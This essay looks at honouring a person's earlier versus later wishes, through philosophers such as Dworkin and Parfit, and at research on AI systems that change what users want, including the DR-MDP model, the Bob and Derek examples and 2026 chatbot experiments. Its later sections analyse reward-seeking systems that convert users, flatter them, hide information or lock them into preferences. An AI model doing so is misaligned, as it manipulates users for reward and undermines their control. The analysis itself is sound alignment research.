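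In medicine, the usual form of precommitment is an advance directive, a document in which people state how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known defence of its authority. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), Dworkin asks why we respect people's choices even when the choices seem bad for them. One answer is that people usually know their own interests best. If so, advance directives carry little weight, because people are poor judges of circumstances they have never been in. Dworkin instead argues that we respect choices because autonomy lets people shape their whole lives according to their own values. On this view, a person who dreads ending life with dementia is judging that life as a whole, so their directive should still be binding once they have dementia.

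Dworkin tests this on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If the man is bleeding to death and, with a clear mind, finds that he wants to live, Dworkin thinks doctors should give him the blood, because his plea is a new exercise of autonomy. But if an accident has deranged him and he then demands blood, Dworkin thinks a transfusion would violate his autonomy. The difference doesn't depend on whether he will regret the transfusion, so doctors should do as the clear-headed man asks even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow.

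So an earlier decision holds only if the person did not reverse it while still in charge of their life. The woman is in charge of hers, so even for Dworkin, one of the strongest defenders of earlier decisions, her later preference counts and the friend should sign. Wanting to avoid a year of dust is not enough to disqualify her, since Dworkin accepts that people can exercise autonomy even when they give in to temptation.

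Dworkin also requires an actual decision that anticipated the present circumstances. Relatives can't substitute their inference that a lifelong athlete would have hated being bedridden. By the same logic, an AI assistant that inferred from a user's years of saving that she wanted a house would have no authority from her to hold her to that goal.

On Dworkin's view, if someone with severe dementia begs for treatment that they refused in writing when they could still decide for themselves, respecting their autonomy means denying it. Dworkin accepts this harsh result, though he allows that we may have other good reasons to give the treatment, or may be unable to refuse.

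Labour is harder to classify. Severe pain can cloud a woman's judgment, but it is also what anaesthesia is meant to relieve. A midwife who dismissed her request for anaesthesia because she was in pain would be ignoring the most relevant fact.

### The Russian who lost his ideals

Parfit describes a case in which the person's later judgment is unimpaired. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

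The wife may feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the middle-aged one can't release her from it. Parfit thinks this makes sense on what he calls the Complex View of personal identity. On this view, a person's survival consists in connections such as memories, intentions and character traits, which can be stronger or weaker. When these connections are weak enough, we can speak of an earlier and a later self, much as we divide a country's history into periods. The wife is then like someone who made a promise to a person who has since died.

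Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that the argument undermines itself. Parfit also holds that people can't bind their later selves by a promise, any more than they can bind someone else. If the middle-aged man is a different self, then the young man has given away another self's inheritance. The wife has aged too, so she may no longer be the self who made the promise. And if losing his ideals counts as the young man's death, she is now his widow, not the wife whose consent the document requires.

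Beck also points out that the husband keeps many memories, projects and traits when he loses his socialism. If connection comes in degrees, he should keep some power to release his wife from her promise. The same is true of the woman with the savings, who remembers making the request, has the same friends and still wants a home of her own. Losing interest in gardens is a small change compared with losing ideals that a person regards as essential, so even on Parfit's view her friend has little reason to treat her as someone else.

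### The case for the person who is here now

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser has argued for decades that advance directives should have less power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, one of her arguments is that a decision can affect only the present and the future. On this view, if a patient's earlier interests went unmet, that is unfortunate, but nobody can meet them now.

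Her other argument, in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (Dresser, 2018), is that people tend to overestimate how much an illness or injury will harm their wellbeing. Many people adjust to a new disability and enjoy life more than others expect. A patient with dementia may have forgotten the values behind a directive, care about different things and show every sign of wanting to live. Dresser wants doctors and families to consider how each option would affect that patient and reject those that would cause pain or distress.

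Dworkin answers, according to the encyclopedia, that some interests outlast the wish behind them. An interest in enjoying dolls ends when a child outgrows them. But a sailor who loved a wooden boat had an interest in its survival, which we can still serve after the sailor dies. Similarly, a person's interest in avoiding a life with dementia could survive after they can no longer understand it.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between the two. Someone in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may be too confused to run their own life but still care deeply about their family. Jaworska argues that as long as patients can value things, their present values should guide their care, and others should help them act on those values. Her view seems more plausible than letting a directive override every present wish, because it distinguishes a person who needs help carrying out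 a decision from one who no longer cares about anything.

Dresser writes about patients who can't easily speak for themselves, so applying her view to a home buyer is an inference. Her first argument implies that the friend should sign, because only the present and future woman will live in the home. But the same argument would also release the smoker from the promise about cigarettes at the moment of craving. To avoid this, we have to count the smoker's future interests as well as the present wish. The forecasting argument fits the woman better, because five years ago she didn't know what a damp cellar smells like or how she would feel about builders, and now she does.

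### Giving each self a vote

Instead of choosing one self, we could count them all. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group whose members are that person's past, present and future selves. The present self makes the decision, like a chief executive who will soon hand over the job. It uses its own beliefs about what will happen, but values each outcome by a weighted average of what the different selves think of it:

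value of an outcome = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + …

where each u is the value that one self gives to the outcome, each w is that self's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The following invented figures apply this to the two homes.

| Self | Weight | House | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years ago | 0.2 | 10 | 3 |
| Now | 0.5 | 4 | 7 |
| After moving in | 0.3 | 8 | 7 |
| Weighted average | | 6.4 | 6.2 |

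The third row shows how the woman would rate each home if she lived in it. The house wins narrowly, but if the earlier self's weight falls to 0.1 and the present self's rises to 0.6, the flat wins by 6.6 to 5.8.

Using each future self's rating of its own home means we can't defend a decision, as people often do, by predicting that the person will be glad of it. Pettigrew imagines a restaurant with two menus. The first offers a pill that makes a diner love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, followed by the sorbet. The second offers a pill that makes the diner hate both, but the ice cream slightly less, followed by the ice cream. Anyone should choose the first menu, even though they will then wish they had the ice cream. Someone who chooses the second will prefer their dessert to the alternative but still hate it. If the woman would be glad of either home after moving in,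 she can't choose between them by predicting that she will be glad.

The theory's results depend heavily on how much weight each self gets. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who share more of the present self's memories and values. He also thinks people owe something to past selves whose sacrifices they benefit from. He imagines a woman who gave up time with friends to practise music and earn good grades. She later lost interest in music, but her grades won her a place to study physics. He thinks she should give some weight to her earlier wish to be a musician. Likewise, the home buyer has her savings because her younger self went without holidays.

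The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to debts of this kind. He argued that if someone throws a book into your house, they can't demand payment for it. One of Pettigrew's replies is that a debt can be real even if nobody may enforce it. That would fit the woman's case well, since she might owe her younger self serious thought about the house. Her friend could remind her of that, but would have no right to collect the debt by keeping her money.

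Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that Pettigrew's theory is too vague about how much weight to give a person's earlier and later values to guide a decision. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but expects that when he retires he will prefer to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando may reasonably bind himself to give the money away, because he is closer to his present self than to his retired self. Burri invents Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and expects to prefer charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give more weight to her later values because they are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows her to do this but doesn't require it.

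### When neither self can know

Some experiences change what people value in ways they can't foresee. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls them transformative. Her main example is becoming a parent, and Pettigrew's blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) adds emigration. People who have never had a child can't know what it will be like for them, and having one may change how they judge the result. Paul concludes that they can't choose by comparing how good each life would be for them, because beforehand they have no standard that covers both. They can instead ask whether they want to find out what they would become.

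Pettigrew replies that people can still estimate how likely they are to acquire various values, for example by looking at how others have fared. Paul worries that someone who decides by statistics about other people no longer chooses from their own point of view. Pettigrew's reply seems adequate for choosing a home, since most people know roughly what living in a flat is like. For deciding whether to have a first child, it gives people a way to choose but may leave them feeling that someone else made the decision.

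If buying the old house would transform the woman, she could not have known at 30 what owning it would do to her, and she still can't know three weeks before signing. Her younger self therefore did not see her true interests more clearly, which removes one reason for refusing her request. Getting close to a goal also does not by itself reveal what life will be like after reaching it.

Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people can work towards values they don't yet have. A student might take a course in classical music because she suspects there is something in it worth loving, though she can't fully explain what until she has learned to hear it. On Callard's view, the standard comes from the person the student is trying to become, not from her earlier self. That later self understands music better and can judge whether the effort was worthwhile.

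This gives the friend a better reason to hesitate than the promise does. Perhaps the woman wanted the old house because she hoped to become someone who can repair a roof and keep a garden alive. If so, her request may come from temporary discouragement, like a music student's wish to skip an opera. The friend could ask her about it. But Callard sees aspiration as something people do for themselves, so refusing to sign would not make the woman a gardener.

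Her account is also hard to apply when someone fails. If the woman gives up, we can't tell whether she has dropped a worthwhile aim or discovered that it was never hers. Success is not proof either, since a person who has joined a cult may also feel that they have become who they were trying to be.

### Wanting only what is available

A later preference may also be a way of coping with disappointment. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster described adaptive preferences, which people form by coming to want only what they can get. He took the title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If prices had risen until the woman could no longer afford a garden, she might have stopped wanting one without noticing why.

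Elster distinguished this from learning, and from deliberately training oneself to want less. One sign is whether the change reverses when the options return. Suppose a relative leaves the woman enough money for a house that has a garden and needs no repairs. If she wants the garden again at once, her indifference probably depended on the price. If she has learned that gardening bores her, the inheritance won't change her mind. The friend can't wait for an inheritance to find out, but can ask her what she would choose if money were no object.

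An adaptive preference can still be a good one to act on. A woman who can't afford a home with a garden may be happier if she comes to prefer a flat without one, and refusing her the flat would not help her get a garden. Discounting adapted preferences is also risky when people are ill or disabled. Outsiders may assume that someone who is content in a wheelchair has merely lowered their expectations, but Dresser suggests that the outsiders are wrong about what such a life is like. Elster's idea is more useful as a reason to offer people more options than as a reason to overrule their preferences.

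### Judging the change instead of the selves

Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, focuses on the process that turns the earlier self into the later one. In a 2023 series of essays on value change, she argues that a change in values is illegitimate to the extent that it undermines a person's ability to determine the course of their own life. A legitimate change leaves people able to examine what is happening to them and to turn back. Music lessons usually meet this standard, but brainwashing does not, even if its victims later approve of the result.

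To apply Ammann's criterion, the friend can look into how the woman changed her mind. If she visited both homes, talked to builders and slept on it, her change of mind is legitimate and the friend should sign. If an estate agent falsely told her that another buyer would take the flat by noon, the friend has a reason to suggest waiting a few more days. The same criterion applies to her earlier plan, since a salesman could have talked her into the house five years ago.

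It can't draw a sharp line, because nearly every influence leaves people some freedom and takes some away. It also has to deal with precommitment, in which people ask for their own freedom to be limited. An agreement the woman can cancel after a week's delay restricts her much less than one she can never cancel, and it still protects her from a choice she makes on a bad afternoon.

### What this means for an AI assistant

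Suppose the woman had made her request to an AI assistant that manages her savings. The simplest policy would be to follow her current wishes and pay for the flat. This keeps her in control and lets her correct the assistant's mistakes. It also avoids lock-in, where people are held to preferences recorded earlier and either can't change them or have the changes ignored. But an assistant that always follows the latest instruction can't help anyone keep a resolution, and it will act even on a wish that a salesman, or the assistant itself, has just created.

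Another proposal is to follow informed wishes, or what people would want on reflection. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an ambitious version for humanity, called coherent extrapolated volition. A modest version would be enough for the woman. If she wants the flat only because she thinks the house has a leaking roof, but the roof is sound, the assistant should tell her so before it does anything else.

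Informed wishes are harder to use when the person hasn't made such a clear error. Two well-informed versions of the same woman may still disagree, one caring more about a garden and the other about a quiet year. Somebody also has to decide which facts are relevant and how long to think. If Paul is right, some of the relevant knowledge is available only to people who have already made the choice. An assistant that overruled her based on its own simulation of her wiser self would be hard to distinguish from one that simply replaced her wishes with its own.

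In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should instead align an AI system with norms suited to its social role, such as that of a general assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those norms. We already expect something like this of professionals. A good accountant doesn't obey a client's every impulse or decide what the client ought to want, but follows rules about honesty, consent and conflicts of interest that still apply when the client's mood changes.

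Users and developers might agree on a rule for savings that a user has asked an assistant to lock away. When the user asks for the money back, the assistant reminds them of the original request and the reasons they gave for it, points out any factual mistakes, waits seven days and then does as they ask. This rule fits most of the arguments above because it takes the earlier preference into account and gives some protection against haste, but still lets a competent user decide in the present. It would need exceptions, since a week is far too long for a woman in labour to wait, and a user who is manic or under threat may need someone else to step in.

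Agreed norms do not entirely avoid the problem of changing preferences, because the people who negotiate them will also change their minds. Those with more power may also get rules that suit them. A bank, for instance, might prefer a waiting period of a year. But people can settle a rule about releases before anyone knows which way a particular user will waver, and they can revise it in public. The woman's friend had only one sentence to go on, and it didn't cover what to do if she had good reasons.

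## What should an AI system do if its actions change what people want?

Choosing between a person's earlier and later wishes is harder for an assistant whose advice produced the later ones. If the assistant had shown the woman only flats for a month, it would be partly responsible for her new wish for a flat. Developers who then counted her purchase as a success would be rewarding the assistant for changing her mind. Training makes a system better at whatever raises its score, so its behaviour depends heavily on whose satisfaction the score measures and when it is measured.

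### A model in which the judge changes

Researchers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the world is in some state, the system takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. The system looks for a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, that gives the highest expected total reward.

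In an ordinary MDP, the reward function never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each frame of mind the person might be in. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has five parts:

- The states of the world, such as whether a learner owns a piano.
- The person's possible "cognitive states", which include anything that affects how they rate the system's actions, such as tastes, beliefs and moods.
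- The actions open to the system.
- A transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state of the world and each next cognitive state, given the current ones and the action.
- A reward function for each cognitive state.

An action can change both the world and the person who will judge the next action. For example, an assistant that books a piano lesson fills an hour of the learner's week and may also make the learner like the piano more.

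Each reward function can rate any step, including those when the person is in a different cognitive state. Similarly, a sober person can say how much they would mind being drunk and cheerful at a funeral, even though they would not mind while drunk.

What counts as a new reward function depends on what developers can distinguish with their methods. Carroll and colleagues doubt that someone who refuses a second breakfast has a new reward function.

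### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing lets him go back to his old self. He rates each action as follows.

| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

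Suppose the developers score the system on Bob's satisfaction at each moment. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 at the first step, while he still objects, and 100 at each later step, for a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The system therefore scores higher by converting him. Over two steps, doing nothing scores higher, because it totals 20 and converting him totals 0.

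The old Bob would rate the three steps of conspiracy theories at −300. The new Bob would rate them at 300, and three steps without them at −300. No policy is best by both reward functions, and Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous. They think recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to scoring each step by the user's preferences at that step, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

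Bob could express a stronger objection to conversion by giving it a worse rating. If he rated it −1,000, the system would need 13 steps to come out ahead instead of three. But the new Bob could raise his ratings too, and then the old Bob could lower his again. Adding up the ratings also assumes that the two Bobs use the same scale, which nobody can check.

A second story uses the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates being nudged when she is tired. Once she has energy, she is glad she was nudged and wants the trainer to keep doing it even when she is tired. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but might let it nudge Diana. A formula that uses only the numbers has to treat both cases the same way, so someone has to judge which kind of influence is acceptable.

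### Derek, who longs to be a poet

Scoring the system by what the person wanted at the start can go wrong, even though later changes in what they want can't raise the score. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and rates each step of it at −10.

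A system that serves Derek's original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there. After 100 steps, his total score is −1,000 by his current preferences, while the system's score has kept rising. The system changes Derek's preferences even though that isn't its goal, because living as a poet makes him stop wanting to be one.

Derek is an extreme example of someone whose goal lost its appeal once he reached it. Most people who get what they wanted just stop thinking about it. But any assistant that measures success by how much its user wanted something beforehand won't distinguish a user who is content afterward from one who is miserable.

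The model also doesn't explain why Derek comes to dislike poetry. He may have learned that poets spend most of the day alone, in which case he could have found this out with little effort by trying it for a month. Or writing may have changed what he cares about, and then he might have learned nothing from a short trial. An assistant would need to know which explanation is right before it could help someone else who wants to be a poet.

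### Eight ways to score the system

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Most add up a rating for each step but differ in which reward function supplies it. The last two columns show what the best policy does, assuming Bob starts as his old self, Derek starts out ambitious, and the system plans at least three steps ahead (or one step under myopic reward).

| Objective | What the system tries to achieve | Bob | Derek |
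|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | High ratings from the person at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | High ratings of every step from the person at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet, then stops at the last step |
| Initial reward | High ratings of every step from the person at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | High ratings from the person as they would have been by then without the system | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
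| Constrained real-time reward | High ratings at each moment, without altering how the person would have developed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | A high rating for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Privileged reward | High ratings by one reward function that the developers chose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | An outcome at least as good as inaction by every reward function the person could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

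Real-time reward fails because a system can score higher by making people easier to please. Final reward is even more permissive, since it ignores earlier objections. Converting Bob raises the score even over a single step, because the new Bob rates his own conversion at 100. The system encourages Derek to write until the last step and then stops, so that he goes back to longing for poetry just before he gives the score. Carroll and colleagues liken final reward to RLHF because people rate a response after it has had its effect. Such scoring can teach a language model to win approval by flattering people or hiding information.

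Under natural shifts reward, the system serves the preferences a person would have developed without it. Derek would have gone on dreaming of poetry, so the system acts on that dream and makes him miserable. This objective also gives the system no reason to help people develop further than they would have alone. The constrained version avoids making Derek miserable by forbidding any influence on preferences, but the same rule would forbid a music teacher from leading pupils to love Bach. In most of the examples, it allows the system only to do nothing.

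A myopic system can't plan to convert someone for the sake of a later reward. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, because he will like the next one. A myopic system is also less useful, since many kinds of help take time to work.

Privileged reward works well if the developers pick the right reward function. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is one such proposal, which uses people's idealised wishes as the standard. But even a well-chosen standard can undermine the preference it is meant to serve. If the developers privilege Derek's ambition, the system will push him out of that ambitious frame of mind by serving it.

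Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, sets two conditions for a policy. The policy must be "unambiguously desirable", meaning that it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. It must also be efficient, meaning that no other unambiguously desirable policy scores higher under one of these reward functions without scoring lower under another. Under ParetoUD, an assistant could not talk the woman into the flat, but it could check the surveyor's report on the house, because she would probably welcome that whichever home she wanted.

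The weakness is that a single objection can block any action. Bob's reward function as a conspiracy theorist can block an action even if he never becomes one, and Diana never gets her nudge. The problem may also grow with the system's abilities, because a more persuasive system could lead people into more frames of mind, each of which could block its actions.

Gershman uses a longer list of states and a single reward function, but this does not avoid the choice, because somebody still has to decide what reward that function assigns to Bob's conversion.

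### When a system keeps people as they are

A system that maximizes initial reward leaves Bob alone only if the developers recorded his wishes before he became a conspiracy theorist. If they recorded his wishes afterwards, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he then returns to his old views by chance and asks the system to stop, it will convert him again, because his request doesn't affect its score.

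This is a severe form of lock-in. If the system only ignored Bob's change of mind, he could still complain, but because it reverses the change, he soon has no objection to raise. Carroll and colleagues give a more ordinary example, a therapy chatbot whose developers learn a user's preferences at the first session. If the user approves of an unhealthy habit of thought during that session, the chatbot may go on encouraging it long after the user would have begun to question it.

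Retraining on new ratings may not free people from the system's influence either. When the developers ask Bob again, he is still a conspiracy theorist and tells them he wants more of the same. His new ratings are sincere, but the system has helped to keep him a conspiracy theorist.

### Why planning less far ahead is not enough

An objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy under it makes the person develop differently than they would have without the system. The influence can be a side effect, as it is with Derek. Since converting Bob is worthwhile only over three or more steps, developers might hope to remove such incentives by making systems plan fewer steps ahead.

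Shortening the system's planning horizon often helps. A system that plans two steps ahead can't learn a manipulation that takes ten. Influence also tends to reduce reward at first, and a short plan leaves less time to make up the loss. Carroll and colleagues consider cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change from one to the other. They prove that if the person's average satisfaction can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will always bring the change about. For example, if the change loses 1,000 units of reward at first and then gains 1 per step, it increases total reward over any period with more than 1,000 of those later steps.

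However, some influence raises ratings at first and does its damage later. Suppose a reader rates an ordinary article 10 and a clickbait headline 12, but loses trust in the site after falling for clickbait and then rates everything 5. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait. A system that plans two steps ahead chooses two ordinary articles, because their ratings total 20, while clickbait followed by an article totals only 17. Planning further ahead protects the reader here, and avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons.

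Even then, the best two-step plan is an article followed by clickbait, which earns 22, because the loss of trust comes after the plan ends. A system that makes a new two-step plan after every article never shows the clickbait, but one that carries out a fixed plan does. The right horizon therefore depends on when each kind of influence produces its gains and losses, and one system may be capable of several kinds at once.

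### What experiments have found

Bob and Derek are fictional, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the developers know every reward function and how each action changes it. Four experiments published in 2026 tested whether talking to an AI system changes what real people say they want or value. None of them trained a system to benefit from such changes, so they provide evidence about whether AI systems influence people, but not about whether systems learn to seek that influence.

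Only one study used persuasion on purpose. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who did poor work. For four of the acts, each person then talked with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their rating, and for four others, they talked with a chatbot that kept to other subjects. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the person had rated an act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5.

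Forty-seven people came back about two weeks later. Their average rating of the acts for which the chatbot had urged leniency fell from 7.5 before the chat to 7.0 just afterwards and 6.8 at the follow-up. The chatbot had urged strictness with only 26 of them, and their average rating of those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of the other acts hardly changed. The paper's abstract describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the differences between the two later ratings were not statistically significant.

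Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people answer again. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so this drift could be mistaken for its influence. The comparison acts can't rule this out because their average rating was already near the middle, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did. A more important limitation is that people rated the same acts each time. They may have changed their minds about a few cases and remembered why, without changing the values they would apply to a new one.

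Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, did test new cases, and they used chatbots instructed not to persuade. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner wants to stay. After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations.

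The chatbots were not supposed to recommend anything or argue for any value, but people who had chatted with them moved towards personal values, such as achievement, and away from social ones, such as caring for others. Compared with the readers, they moved 0.31 to 0.43 points on a questionnaire with a six-point scale, a small to medium effect. Most of the shift came from a stronger interest in success and status, while their raw ratings of concern for others changed little. The chats took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so some of the effect could come from extra thinking time.

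The difference had almost vanished by the end of the next dilemma, which took about six minutes and involved no AI. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the conversation changed which values were active during the decision, not people's lasting priorities. A temporary shift can still matter if someone accepts the job before it fades.

The longest trial measured whom people want to confide in. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI and asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice, and they describe no instruction to persuade anyone. The share of people who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, and the share who would choose a human fell from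 82.1 to 76.5 percent (people could choose both).

| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The trial had no group without AI, so the overall rise might partly reflect other events that month. The differences between topics are better evidence, because people were randomly assigned to topics. But the final analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and the three groups already differed before the first conversation. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. People also reported whom they would choose, not whom they actually turned to.

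Two shorter experiments by the same researchers suggest learning is part of the explanation. Participants spent five minutes talking about an emotional experience with either a supportive chatbot or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70 percent of those who had talked to the chatbot would choose AI the next time, compared with 46 percent of those who had talked to a stranger. People rated the chatbot as more supportive than they had expected, which could change their choice without changing what they want from a confidant. Most of the gap came from people who moved towards humans after talking to one, since the group sizes imply that about 68 percent of the chatbot group and 62 percent of the other group had picked AI beforehand.

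An AI system that agrees with people can also change their preferences. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 people to an AI system that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or none. Those given a system discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The agreeable system had instructions to affirm users' views, but not to turn them against their friends.

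People normally prefer to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the agreeable system than with the neutral one. Satisfaction with real-world social life was also slightly lower, at 5.51 compared with 5.70, though people spent no less time with others. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three systems, and 55 percent most wanted to keep using the agreeable one. A developer who gave users the system they chose would therefore often give them the one that made their social lives feel a little worse.

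None of the four experiments varied how close people were to a goal, so we don't know whether a chatbot sways someone more easily a week before a race than six months before it. To find out, researchers could give runners the same chatbot conversation at randomly chosen times before a race and ask about their plans before the conversation, right after it and some weeks later.

### Proposals for limiting influence

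*Constructive Alignment* starts from the view that AI systems can't avoid influencing people and should do so within limits. It objects to ParetoUD because inaction always passes the test, so a system that follows it would probably do nothing most of the time. Its own proposal lets a system pursue its best estimate of a person's wellbeing, subject to five constraints:

- The system must not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants and their goals, identity and values.
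- The person must not be too dissatisfied with the result when they look back.
- The system may move the person's preferences only so far from where they would otherwise have been.
- The system must not, on average, add to the factual errors behind those preferences.
- The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The limit on influence has two parts, a maximum gap at any one time and a maximum total for all the gaps. Suppose the woman's preference for the house would have stayed at 60 out of 100 without an assistant. With one, it falls to 58 after one week, 55 after two and 52 after three. The gaps from 60 are 2, 5 and 8, which add up to 15. If the maximum gap is 10 and the maximum total is 20, the assistant is within both limits.

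If the gap then stays at 8, the total still reaches 23 in the fourth week. A fixed allowance therefore runs out eventually after any lasting change, including one the woman is grateful for. The other limit is meant to slow influence down, but it would let the assistant move her by 10 points in a single afternoon. A developer could fix both problems by limiting how much the gap grows each week.

Some of the constraints can prevent harms that others would allow. Bob approves of his conversion afterwards, so asking for his approval doesn't protect him, but a limit on influence might have prevented the conversion. The proposal leaves the hardest choices open, including how to measure preferences, how strict each limit should be and what to compare the person with. For a pupil, the right comparison may be a pupil with a human tutor rather than one with no teacher. For someone with an addiction,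 the path they would have taken without help is a poor standard. The paper reports no experiment, so we don't know whether a system could follow these rules in practice.

A different approach is to let the system keep up with changing norms instead of holding it to an old record. This would avoid pulling people back to values they have left behind, a danger Tomašev and colleagues warned about. Carroll and colleagues think their model could describe a whole society whose shared preferences change. Bob's problem would then occur on a larger scale. If a popular assistant makes people more tolerant of flattery, and its developers update its rules to match, the assistant has loosened its own rules.

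Developers could also have a system ask regularly for renewed consent, which would give people a chance to leave an arrangement that no longer suits them. A converted Bob would renew, so the system should show him what he said the first time, and preferably ask him after he has had a break from it. The experiments suggest how long the break should be, though this is an inference. A shift like the one Rahman and colleagues measured would be gone after a few minutes, but the moral judgements in Hong Kong were still different after two weeks.

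### An assistant whose user is close to a goal

How a company earns its money matters most here. People work hardest when they have nearly finished and ease off once they succeed. A system that maximises use might therefore learn to keep people one step from a goal, by dividing the work into many small targets or setting a new target as soon as they reach the previous one. This is an inference from the goal gradient, and no experiment has tested it. The behaviour would be hard to notice, because users would look motivated. Developers can reduce the incentive by not rewarding a system for users' activity when they are close to a goal.

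Suppose an assistant has no such incentive and has been helping the woman buy the house. Three weeks before signing, she says she would rather have the flat. ParetoUD and the limit on influence both compare the assistant's actions with doing nothing, but near a deadline it is unclear what doing nothing means. If the assistant stops sending documents, the purchase of the house falls through. If it keeps following her earlier instructions, she may soon have paid a deposit. Either could decide the matter for her, so she and the assistant need to agree beforehand on what it will do if her instructions conflict.

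The constraints in *Constructive Alignment* would allow the assistant to help in some ways. It could correct a false belief, for example that another buyer will take the flat by noon. It could also ask both sellers for another week, which keeps her options open while her wishes are unclear. It should not send her sunny photographs of the garden, even if it has good evidence that she will be happier in the house.

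One objection is that this is paternalistic. She has asked for the flat, and an assistant that responds with questions and delays treats her decision as a symptom of a problem. The longer it waits, the more it resembles the trainer who won't leave Diana on her couch, when Diana may be tired and right to stay there. To answer this objection, the assistant has to keep the delay short and let her end it herself.

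Other users would complain that the assistant is too passive. A first-time parachutist who wavers at the door of the plane may want to hear "You'll be fine", and an assistant that only lists facts would fail that person. The assistant could ask in advance, when the user is neither frightened nor elated, how hard it should push. This is again a privileged reward, because it favours the user's calm judgement over the frightened one, but the user has chosen it and can withdraw that choice at the door.

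Derek's ambition is steady, so his assistant would have no late change of mind to question, and he would ask it for encouragement. The assistant could suggest that he spend a month writing before he gives up his other work, and introduce him to a few people who have been poets for ten years. If he still wants to go ahead, it should help him, then ask him regularly how he likes the life and be as willing to help him leave it as it was to help him start.
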